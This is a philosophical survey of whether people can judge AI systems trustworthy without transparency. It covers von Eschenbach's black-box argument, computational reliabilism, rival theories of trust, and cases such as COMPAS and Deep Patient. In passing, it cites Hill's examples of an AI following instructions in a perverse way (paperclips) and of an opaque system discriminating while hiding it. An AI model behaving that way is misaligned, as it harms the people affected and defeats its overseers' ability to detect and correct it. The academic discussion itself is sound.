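# Transparency and the judgement that an agent will act in one's behalf

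## Trust, reliance and acting in someone's behalf

People often hand tasks to others. A broker invests their savings, a doctor diagnoses their illness, and a committee or, increasingly, a computer program assesses loan applications. Whoever hands over a task has to form a view on whether the other party can do it and whether they will do it for the good of the person who asked. Philosophers discuss both questions under the heading of trust. In this section, the *agent* is whoever or whatever carries out the task, human or automated, and the *judge* is the person who must decide whether to hand it over.

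The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that a person cannot tell whether an agent will act in her behalf without some insight into how and why it acts, which is a problem for AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. Defenders of *computational reliabilism* disagree, holding that suitable signs of a system's reliability can justify belief in its output even when its workings stay hidden. Both sides use terms that philosophers developed, mostly since the 1980s, to describe dealings between people.

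### Who trusts whom, and with what

"She trusts him" usually leaves out what she trusts him to do. *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. A patient can trust a doctor to choose the right drug without having a view on whether the doctor could mend a car. The moral philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), preferred a variant in which A trusts B *with* something A values, such as a child, a secret or a sum of money. This version makes clear that B has some freedom to decide how to look after it, and must understand the limits of that freedom. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He may mean well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter.

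The agent's freedom also makes trust risky. A judge can reduce the risk by watching the agent closely or restricting what it can do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past some point more monitoring and constraint mean less trust.

Trust is an attitude A has towards B, whereas trustworthiness is a property of B, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, since they didn't know she was unqualified. Conversely, prejudice about race, gender or class can lead people to doubt someone who deserves their trust. A survey of whether the public trusts a product therefore measures only the attitude, while someone judging whether an agent will act in their behalf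 needs to know whether the agent is trustworthy.

### What reliance leaves out

McLeod, following the philosopher Richard Holton, defines relying on something as planning around the supposition that it will happen. A person can rely on something while having doubts about it. By this definition, people rely on alarm clocks, bus timetables and each other's habits.

Von Eschenbach gives the example of a barista at a local coffee shop who fills orders quickly and correctly. A customer has good evidence of the barista's competence and plans her morning around it, but as far as the coffee goes, her reliance doesn't amount to trust in any rich sense. If the drink comes out wrong, she will be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. Now suppose she has told the barista that she has a severe nut allergy. She is counting on the barista to care whether she comes to harm, even when the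 queue is long and nobody would notice a shortcut. A careless substitution would now wrong her, even though the barista and the drink are the same as before.

Baier used reactions of this kind as her test for trust. Those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular walk, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers mostly kept the word "betrayed" and dropped the rest of the phrase. This makes trust sound grander than Baier intended. For example, a friend who forgets to water the plants has let someone down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word for the lapse.

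In practice, trust and reliance mix. Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard the shelves against poisoners. The shopper may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cost him much.

Some theorists see no need to distinguish trust from reliance. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the subjective probability, assessed before one can check, that someone will do a particular thing. On this definition, someone deciding whether to trust an agent needs only a good estimate of that probability. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Karen Jones objects that such accounts count an agent as trustworthy whenever anything in the agent's psychology is enough to produce the action, whether fear, habit, vanity or virtue. This leaves out the person who trusts and treats trustworthiness as a relation between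 an agent and a deed. Jones adds that such a broad category explains nothing and does not show how to increase trustworthiness.

Even someone who only wants the job done should perhaps care about an agent's motives, because they affect what the agent does when conditions change. An agent who performs out of fear and one who performs out of conscience may have identical records until the threat is gone.

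### Four accounts of the extra factor

Most philosophers therefore describe trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Someone judging whether an agent will act in her behalf would look for different evidence under each of the four best-known proposals.

Baier holds that to trust someone is to depend on their good will toward oneself, rather than on their dependable habits, their fear, or any other motive compatible with ill will. On this view, the person judging an agent has to find out how the agent is disposed toward her or toward what she cares about. Baier's standard for reasonable trust is fairly low. It requires good grounds for confidence in the agent's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. In her later Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier described trust as part feeling, part belief and part will, with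 the belief covering the other person's good will and competence. The belief is the part that evidence most directly supports or undermines.

Critics of the good-will account argue that relying on someone's good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. People trust strangers for directions without presuming any warmth, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Broadening "good will" to include conscientiousness, honesty and integrity would accommodate the case of strangers, but Jones, who once held a version of this view, came to think that the term would then mean only that *some* positive motive is present.

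Jones now emphasizes how the agent responds to the other person's dependence. Roughly, B is trustworthy for A in some domain if and only if B is competent there and, if A came to depend on her in it, would treat that dependence as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason need not be overriding, so an emergency elsewhere can excuse a failure to act, though a better offer presumably can't. The motives for this responsiveness can vary. A friend may respond out of affection and a physician out of professional conscience. Jones excludes fear, and her argument for doing so gives a judge a test of whether the dependence would still move the agent if she knew there was no longer any prospect of retaliation. If it wouldn't, she was responding to the threat of punishment rather than to the dependence.

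The judge must also establish that the agent can recognise when someone is counting on it, and for what. Jones notes that a well-meaning person from a very different culture may fail to recognise this, as may an officious person who thinks everybody is counting on her. A difficulty is that trust-responsive theories of this sort seem to require the agent to be aware of the dependence, whereas Baier thought that people constantly trust one another without the trusted party ever knowing it.

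Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, explains trust by incentives. A trusts B because B wants their relationship to continue and so has her own reason to take A's interests into account. Hardin calls this *encapsulated interest*, because B's interests come to include A's. The judge then has to find out whether the agent would lose something if the relationship ended, and which of the judge's interests it must serve to keep the relationship going. This evidence is comparatively easy to get, since contracts, fees and repeat business are easier to inspect than goodwill.

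The weakness shows up in an example that Hardin himself took from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer have an arrangement to use army funds for private gain. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that the arrangement ever existed. Jones takes this to prove that Trifonov was never responsive to the officer's dependence and had only acted for a while as though he were. McLeod's objection concerns interests that the agent can safely ignore. She imagines a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he likes having them around to daydream about. He has good reason to keep the relationship going, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew what it was. A judge who follows Hardin should therefore ask when the relationship is due to end, and what the agent could do before then without consequences.

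Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither attitude fits. Hawley's partner might come to rely on her to cook every evening, but she has never committed to doing so, and he would not be justified in feeling betrayed if she didn't cook. The University of St Andrews' profile *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the case of a doctor who suggests a treatment other than the opioids a patient wants. The doctor never had a commitment to supply opioids, so the refusal is not a ground for distrust. Failing to work for the patient's health would be, because a doctor's role carries that commitment.

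Here the judge has to find out what the agent has committed to, whether by explicit promise or by taking on a role, and whether it keeps such commitments. Promises are often public, so this is perhaps the least intrusive of the four inquiries. Implicit commitments are harder to establish, because the parties may disagree about what the agent took on. The philosopher Andrew Kirton has also described a case in which someone trusted others to set a commitment aside. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, trusted his navy rescuers to disregard their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers followed that duty.

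All four accounts were developed for trust in people, and it isn't obvious how far they extend to machines. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that good will requires a psychology, which factory robots and self-driving cars lack, yet there is plainly an answer to whether a given self-driving car is trustworthy. Hawley's account looks easier to apply, since one could read a machine's commitments off its design. Simion and Kelp object that bad design would then excuse a machine's failures. A cancer-detection program that wasn't designed to detect the most common tumours could keep all its "commitments" by doing everything its design calls for, but no hospital should want it. They would instead base a machine's obligations on its function. Durán and Pozzi report that other philosophers conclude that people can only rely on machines, and that it is a mistake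 to talk of trusting them.

### Opacity, and three things one might see

A finished job doesn't show an agent's motives or incentives, or whether the agent keeps promises when nobody is looking. *Transparency* is access to how and why an agent does a task, in a form that whoever is judging the agent can understand. *Opacity* is the lack of transparency.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, traces opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a lender keeps its scoring formula to itself. The second is lack of expertise, as when the lender publishes the formula as computer code that the applicant can't read. The third is the character and scale of the system, which can prevent even an expert with full access and plenty of time from understanding it. The distinction is useful because the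 remedies differ. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing skill, but neither does much about complexity. Human agents can be opaque in similar ways. A committee may meet behind closed doors, a surgeon may give an explanation that the patient can't follow, and an experienced clinician may have a hunch that she can't explain herself.

Deep neural networks are the standard example of systems that are opaque because they are complex. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. A *deep* network has many layers. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them slightly over a huge number of examples until the outputs come out right. The makers can therefore print out every weight,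 hundreds of billions in the larger systems, and still be unable to say what rule the weights together implement.

Opacity also depends on the observer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in a 2009 paper on computer simulation, defined a process as opaque *to someone* when that person doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The lender's formula is opaque to the applicant but not to the lender's engineers. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers on AI use "opacity" for a property of the system, while others use it for the situation of the person facing it. Two people arguing about whether a system is opaque may therefore be talking about different problems.

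A system can also be transparent in more than one respect. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, knowledge of how programmers realised it in code, and knowledge of how that code ran on particular hardware and data. A driver may know, for example, that her navigation app estimates the travel time along each possible route and picks the quickest. She can then understand why it avoids the town centre at rush hour. But if a programmer typed the wrong speed limit for one class of road, someone would have to find that mistake in the code. And if the app sent her to a closed bridge because her phone had failed to download the latest map, she would need to know what happened in that particular run to understand why.

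Creel separates the three kinds of transparency because a person rarely needs all of them and can seek the one that serves the task. The driver who wants to know whether to believe the app tomorrow might only have to check the date on the map. The makers of a deep network have its code and can log every number in a run, but they mostly lack knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the procedure that the weights carry out after training.

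## Why the judge needs to know how and why an agent acts

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach works out what trust between people requires before he turns to machines. His prose argument is easier to test as a list of steps, where A is the person handing over a task, B is the agent and X is the task.

1. A has good grounds for trusting B to do X only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent at X.
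2. A must also have good reason to believe that B would act in A's behalf in doing X.
3. Acting in A's behalf means doing X in the right way and for the right reasons, by the standard of A's interests, values and commitments.
4. A therefore needs some insight into how and why B does X.
5. Nobody has this insight into deep neural networks.
6. Nobody can therefore judge a deep neural network trustworthy, however reliable it is.

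The phrase "good grounds" makes the claim weaker than von Eschenbach's. He wrote that A trusts B only if A judges B trustworthy. That is too strong as a description of how people behave, and he admits there are exceptions. Someone may trust a newcomer with a small job to find out what he is like, or in the hope that he will live up to that trust.

Von Eschenbach also defines trustworthiness by what A has good reason to believe, which makes B's trustworthiness depend on A's evidence. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe a joker who surrounds a trustworthy person with false evidence that she is untrustworthy. People who see this evidence shouldn't trust her, but she is as trustworthy as before. It is therefore safer to read von Eschenbach's conclusion as a claim about what people can judge, since an opaque system might be trustworthy without anyone being able to tell.

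### The broker who makes money from coal

Von Eschenbach uses the example of a broker to show that competence and honesty aren't enough. A client gives her money to invest and expects a reasonable return. He judges her competent and has reason to believe that she won't steal from him. He is strongly committed to sustainability and to fighting climate change. The broker knowingly puts his money into fossil-fuel companies or coal power plants, and he gets the return he wanted. Von Eschenbach thinks the client might still be justified in feeling betrayed, especially if the broker knew what he cared about.

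The story is convincing, but it supports the need to know *how* the broker invests better than the need to know *why*. The client could discover the coal by reading a list of his holdings, without considering her motives. Her motives would matter if she bought only wind-farm funds because they paid her the highest commission this year. The client's holdings would then look exactly as he wishes, but she might buy coal next year if the coal funds paid her more.

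Whether this second broker acts in the client's behalf depends on which part of von Eschenbach's definition one uses. He first asks that an agent act consistently with the person's values, "or at the very least not in opposition to" them, and she does. But he adds that those values should give the agent some reason for acting, and the client's values give this broker none.

If the client can spell out a value beforehand, he can write it into his instructions, for example as "no coal". The list of holdings would then show whether the broker had done the job, and the difference between the result and how she reached it would largely disappear. But instructions don't help with cases that neither of them foresaw, such as a fund that buys old coal plants to close them early. The broker then has to use the discretion that Baier thought essential to trust, and the client depends on whatever guides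 her in using it.

It is also unclear whose values count. Von Eschenbach says that an agent who violates justice or the law isn't trustworthy either. A client might want his money kept away from any company that employs immigrants, and a broker who ignored that wish would respect justice but go against the client's commitments. Von Eschenbach doesn't say which should take priority. This conflict doesn't arise in the broker story because the client's cause is respectable.

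### Reasons rather than mechanisms

Von Eschenbach asks for fairly modest insight. The client wants to know which principles or motives lead the broker to choose one investment over another. A complete description of the broker's brain would not help the client decide whether to hire her, and von Eschenbach thinks a complete description of a neural network's inner workings would fall short in the same way.

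Von Eschenbach asks only for an understanding of why a system produced one particular output, which computer scientists call *local* interpretability. He doesn't ask for *global* interpretability, an understanding of the system's whole logic. He compares this to what a patient needs from a doctor. The patient needs to see that the doctor is competent and is recommending the treatment because it is in his interests, but he doesn't need to understand the biology of the disease, which might take years of study. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust in the findings of science that uses AI doesn't need full transparency, and von Eschenbach's demand is compatible with that view.

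An explanation of a single decision may even be too little for judging whether an agent will act in one's behalf. A doctor's reason for today's prescription helps the patient decide whether to take today's pills. Whether he should remain her patient depends on what will guide her later decisions, and her reason for one prescription is evidence about that only if similar considerations guide the others. Someone about to hand over a long series of decisions probably needs to know the main considerations that guide the agent across the sort of cases it will meet, which is more than a local explanation of one decision but less than a global explanation of the agent.

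### From good reason to insight

The weakest step is from the claim that A needs good reason to believe B would act in A's behalf to the claim that A needs insight into how and why B acts. Von Eschenbach supports it by saying that without such knowledge A is "unable to be sure" what B will do. But the earlier steps required only good reason, which A can get in several ways without examining anybody's reasoning.

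The client might know, for example, that the broker works for a firm which sells only fossil-free funds and dismisses anyone who goes outside them. This is evidence from incentives, the kind he should look for on Hardin's account. He might have a sister who shares his views on the climate, has used the broker for ten years and recommends her. Or he might learn that the broker once gave up a large commission on a coal fund when no client would have noticed. None of this is proof, and neither is a frank conversation with the broker about her motives. The firm could change its policy, the sister could be wrong, and the broker might have had some other reason for turning the commission down.

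Von Eschenbach could reply that all three are forms of insight. Incentives are part of why the broker acts, and refusing a commission shows what she puts first. His wording leaves room for this, since he speaks of knowing how an agent intends to carry out a task "or typically does". But the reply creates a dilemma. If all evidence about an agent's motives counts as transparency, the thesis becomes the nearly trivial claim that having good reason to believe an agent has certain motives requires evidence about those motives. It also no longer excludes opaque machines, because a machine's past conduct under something like temptation could be evidence of the same kind. If only inspection of the agent's actual reasoning counts, the thesis has content but seems false of ordinary trust. Parents leave their children with babysitters, and passengers board planes, without inspecting anyone's reasoning.

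A weaker claim is still true. Evidence supports the belief that an agent will act in A's behalf only to the extent that the evidence would be less likely if the agent were serving some other end. A year of good returns is not evidence that a broker is loyal, because a commission-hunting broker would have produced the same returns. The refused commission is evidence, because a commission-hunting broker would have been less likely to refuse it. So A needs evidence that distinguishes between agents who have behaved alike so far but would behave differently later, and inspecting their reasoning is one way to get it. How much A needs to inspect it depends on what other evidence there is and how much discretion the agent will have in situations nobody has planned for.

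Von Eschenbach's own example of a faulty algorithm fits this weaker claim better than his original one. Several American courts and probation offices use COMPAS, a commercial program, to predict which offenders will commit further crimes. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants, and was more likely to give white defendants a low rating they shouldn't have had. They compared its predictions with what people later did, which revealed the disparity without the formula but didn't settle what caused it. Later researchers questioned the conclusion about racial bias, and said that other serious concerns remain hidden because the program isn't open to inspection.

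### Whether a machine can act in anyone's behalf

Von Eschenbach extends the argument to machines with the example of Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler programs or people did, but the researchers couldn't say how it reached its predictions. He concludes that people might judge such a system reliable, but they lack evidence that it works in a way consistent with their interests.

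This assumes that a machine could act in someone's behalf. Philosophers who reject talk of trusting machines call it a category mistake, and think we should ask instead whether to trust the people who design and use the machine. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, is willing to speak of trusting AI systems, but he too holds that machines only execute processes and never act in the philosophical, ethical or legal sense.

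If the category-mistake view is right, even a fully transparent machine, such as a clock with a glass back, can't be judged trustworthy, so opacity isn't the obstacle for neural networks. Von Eschenbach's conclusion about opacity therefore depends on a machine being able, in some sense, to act in a person's behalf, and he never quite says what that sense is. He observes that the line between artefacts and persons is becoming less clear and that people are increasingly vulnerable to AI. He then moves the question to the whole arrangement of people and devices around the system.

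A thin sense of why an agent acts might be enough. A loan program has no motives, but one can still ask which facts about an applicant its decisions depend on, and whose interests it will serve by depending on them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reach a similar idea in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* through Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires rather than by describing physics or design. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she had an expensive week and is saving for a house, not a catalogue of her brain states. They suggest that the nearest equivalent for a program is the weight it gave to different factors. For instance, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night.

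The driver now knows what moved the price, but not whether the insurer built the program to match prices to risk or to find customers who are unlikely to shop around. That purpose matters at least as much in judging whose behalf the program acts in. Describing machines as having beliefs and desires can also mislead. Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, argues that the features that make a robot easy to understand as a creature with a mind tend to hide the factors that determine its decisions. He also finds little evidence that people see robots this way, or trust them more when they do. In one study of rock-paper-scissors, people's brains reacted differently depending on whether they thought they were playing a person or a machine.

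Simion and Kelp propose basing a machine's obligations on its function, which doesn't require the machine to have motives. A heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that can't is malfunctioning, although no heart intends anything. An artefact can have a function because its designer intends it to do something, or because things of its type have done something useful in the past, which helps explain why people still make them. A knife has the function of cutting for both reasons. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the function that comes from past usefulness, so they can fault the cancer-detection program that misses common tumours by design.

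An AI system is then maximally trustworthy at a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations its functions give it, and the closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is. Transparency isn't a general requirement on this account, but some systems' functions require it. A credit-scoring program plausibly ought to be explainable, because people whose mortgage application fails need to know why in order to improve their credit score. Simion and Kelp think that explaining a complicated medical diagnosis would give most patients little understanding anyway, and that a diagnostic program can be trustworthy without being explainable.

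Critics have raised several objections to this account. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song prefers to keep good will as a condition of trustworthiness and attribute it to the people around a reliable machine. Song also objects that if AI systems can be trustworthy, they must be able to betray people, which seems absurd. Kelp and Simion answer that it may not be. Following Hawley, they suggest that trust, unlike reliance, involves being entitled to expect something and not merely able to predict it, and that people are entitled to expect a machine to do what it is for. This probably stretches the word "betrayal" too far. Someone stuck in a lift was entitled to expect it to work, but is more likely to feel betrayed by the company that skipped the maintenance than by the lift.

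Dong-yong Choi doubted that having a function creates any obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that a machine ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs has done nothing wrong. The qualification is reasonable, but it means the judge has to find out which conditions count as normal for the system and whether hers are among them.

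YouTube's recommender is a harder case. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that the account explains cancer-detection programs well, since their function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends to systems with other functions. Kelp and Simion set out the problem this way: the recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Their account would then apparently make it maximally trustworthy. They accept most of this. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as a gangster who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. They say the harm is a reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but doesn't affect how trustworthy it is.

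This is consistent. The gangster is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, and his victims have no reason to entrust anything to him. But it doesn't answer a viewer's question, which is whether the recommender picks videos for her good. On Kelp and Simion's account, she would first have to find out what the system is for and whether its function includes serving her. She may not need to inspect its internals to do that, since she could learn more about its function from how the company makes its money than from the system's weights.

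### Humans are opaque too

Even if machines can act in someone's behalf, it may be unfair to demand more insight into them than anyone has into people. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. They collect evidence that human decisions are much less transparent than people's stated reasons suggest. A human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for an unshaven one. Judges in court are about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors. Judges who have already settled on an outcome they think is fair may search the precedents until they find one that supports it. Even when a judge states how much weight each factor received in sentencing, nobody can observe the mental process that assigned the weights.

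Involving more people in a decision doesn't necessarily help. Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if he gave a reason, even when the reason was only that he had to make copies. They argue that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides. They make an exception for machines that become much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people, which we could fairly hold to a higher standard.

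Much of this does not apply to von Eschenbach's view. Zerilli and colleagues mainly object to the demand to see a system's "innards", as when a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 to delay some uses of neural networks until the networks could give full explanations. Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the sort of reasons people give, and von Eschenbach wants roughly the same. They disagree about whether an explanation constructed after the event, without tracing what really happened, is good enough. Zerilli and colleagues think it is, because people get by with such explanations all the time.

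Von Eschenbach replies to the double-standard objection by shifting the judgement from the AI to the experts through whom most people trust it. These experts can give their reasons in everyday terms, he says, so the same standard applies throughout. In his hospital example, the patient trusts the physician, who trusts a technician, who can presumably understand explanations of the network. This leaves the difficulty with the technician, who still has to judge the network using explanatory software that von Eschenbach describes as limited.

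Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, has a better answer. He grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but denies that the same amount of transparency is therefore enough for AI. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe. Everybody knows that a person will duck when a bat swings at his face, even though nobody fully understands how the brain makes him do it. AI systems vary a great deal in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's extreme example is a system that finds some strange way of following its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose. A more ordinary example is discrimination, where people will go on being racist in predictable ways but an opaque system may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. He adds that if there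 were humans as varied and fast-changing as AI, and as indifferent to other people's concerns as it may be, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. However, according to researchers whose work Young (2022) reports, people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide. This may explain why people hold algorithms to a higher standard, but it doesn't refute Hill. We can be quite wrong about how a doctor's mind works and still predict fairly well what she will do, because we have met many other people. Hill's claim about AI in general may not hold for every system, though. A program that nobody updates gives its answers in the same way every day, while a physician may decide differently when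 tired.

Wood goes further than Zerilli and colleagues and argues that trust has never required transparency. He follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the language of trust for four qualities: being capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Wood imagines an opaque military system that testers have tried under a huge range of conditions. It always does its job, so they can call it capable, and each further test without a failure supports calling it reliable. If it also holds back whenever the target is unclear or many civilians are likely to die, they might reasonably call it ethical. The testers can judge these three qualities without seeing how the system works inside. Wood adds that people are opaque too, and we trust them in all four ways.

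Wood thinks trust rests on something closer to familiarity. He compares the people who work with such systems to dog handlers. A Labrador trained to retrieve game and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object on command, but the first will bolt after it and the second will look after its owner on the way. A handler who has worked with a dog for years comes to sense when it is about to misbehave, often without being able to say how. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

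Wood and von Eschenbach disagree partly about words. Tests that show when a weapon holds back are evidence of how it typically carries out its task, and von Eschenbach's wording allows such evidence. They also disagree in substance, and there Wood's example leaves a gap. If the civilians in every test wore bright clothing, a system that had learned to spare people in bright clothing would pass without having learned to spare civilians. Calling a system ethical because it passed assumes that whatever produced its restraint in the tests will also produce it in the field. Wood's list of qualities also omits sincerity, which is the one that behaviour alone is least able to establish.

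The comparison with pets shows that owners trust their dogs, but not that the dogs are trustworthy. Owners may be wrong to trust their dogs more than a psychologist would, and Wood himself notes that familiarity may not lead to accurate predictions without some technical knowledge. Familiarity also takes time, and a developer can replace an AI system with a new version before users have learned the old one's habits.

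### Reasons that moved an agent and reasons that justify its act

Both sides speak of an agent's "reasons", a word with two meanings. A *motivating* reason is the consideration that actually led someone to act. A *justifying* reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not anyone acted on it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with a man named John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. He could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered. His wish to find out explains why he gives blood but doesn't justify it, because he puts the people who might receive the blood at risk.

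Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system's decisions need justifying reasons, and that these are available even when nobody can find out what caused the decisions. For example, a program might rank a hundred patients for kidney transplants and put fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of fifty black patients in their twenties, all in good health. No one would have to look inside the program to see that this ranking is very hard to defend. Understanding a program also isn't enough to make it trustworthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully visible program that allocates organs fairly except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People would trust it less once they understood it. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

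They model this on the appeal court. An American federal appeal judge reviewing a trial asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to work out what went on in his mind, and the decision can stand even if she suspects that he favours prosecutors.

That seems right for a decision that somebody has already made and somebody else can reverse. Similarly, a doctor who checks each of a program's recommendations before acting on it can often manage without knowing what produced it, provided she can assess it herself. The broker's client, however, hands over his money before the broker has made any of the choices he is worried about, so he has to predict them. A sound justification for her last investment doesn't help him much if she made it for the commission, because her commission and his interests may conflict next time. To predict her choices, he needs to know something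 about her motivating reasons.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, but they treat it as an extreme exception. If only the stated reasons counted, a bribe shouldn't matter as long as those reasons were sound. It matters partly because a trial judge settles many questions that an appeal court is reluctant to reopen, such as which witnesses to believe. Once the court learns of the bribe, it can no longer assume the judge settled them honestly. The broker's client has the same problem with every investment decision he never sees.

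## What a record of good results can show

The client will never see most of the broker's decisions, but he can find out how her earlier clients did. A patient can ask a surgeon how her previous operations went, and a bank can ask the seller of a loan program how many of the applicants it approved later defaulted. A *track record* is the observed results of an agent's past work, without information on how or why they came about. It is usually the first evidence a judge gets, and sometimes the only.

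A hospital would have had to judge Deep Patient, von Eschenbach's example of an opaque system, almost entirely by comparing the diseases it predicted with the diagnoses that patients later received. Von Eschenbach thought this comparison could show only that the system was reliable. Other writers think that reliability, properly established, is enough.

### Believing what nobody can check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from computer simulations, which can run through more steps than a person could ever check. If scientists had to survey every step before they could justifiably believe a result, they could justifiably believe hardly any. Durán and Formanek look for the justification outside the program instead, and borrow from Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.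 Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which doesn't follow if a bad machine made today's cup by luck.

Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers, holding that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable system produced it. Goldman didn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They require a researcher who cites a test as a sign of reliability to be able to give reasons for thinking the test is good. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

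Durán and Formanek's "Grounds for Trust" lists four sources of reliability for computer simulations. The first is *verification and validation*, which they consider weightier than expert opinion. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation compares its output with measurements of the world. The second, *robustness analysis*, checks whether differently built models agree. One team, for example, compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with another that represented linked populations. The other two sources are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and the knowledge of experts.

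Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says that reliability is a propensity, meaning what the system would do over an appropriate range of cases, and not merely a matter of past results. He now sorts his *reliability indicators* into three groups: how well the system performs technically, how well its makers have built in the relevant scientific knowledge, and whether other people have tested, debated and replicated its results.

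Durán shows why good performance isn't enough, using the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it couldn't simply fit any labels it was given. Durán still denies that the network's results could justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network didn't take into account.

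His verdict seems right, but it is harder to reconcile with his definition than he suggests. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and the network apparently did so on these photos. He needs a reason to expect that it would stop doing so on other photos. He offers one only in a footnote, where he doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set. Knowledge of criminology matters because it gives grounds for that doubt before anyone has collected the new photos.

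The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, is a better case for his indicators. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent an overdose when the software failed. Someone who had looked into the testing could have found reason to worry before the first accident, when the count of successful treatments showed no sign of a problem.

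Durán also mentions sympathetically Ratti and Graves's proposal to count documentation of the developers' motives as a sign of reliability. Such documentation is evidence about why a system does what it does, so computational reliabilism is closer to von Eschenbach's demand for insight than it first appears. But its supporters mostly use it to answer a narrower question than von Eschenbach's. Durán and Pozzi treat computational reliabilism and transparency as ways of establishing reliance, and discuss separately the extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance.

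Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and add an argument against transparency. Suppose a hospital buys a second program that marks the areas of a scan that affected the first program's diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the second program is right about the first. If a third program supplies that reason, the same problem returns. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers that the series can stop early because some explanatory tools use methods that people can follow. One such tool finds the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Its result is correct but leaves most of the system unexplained.

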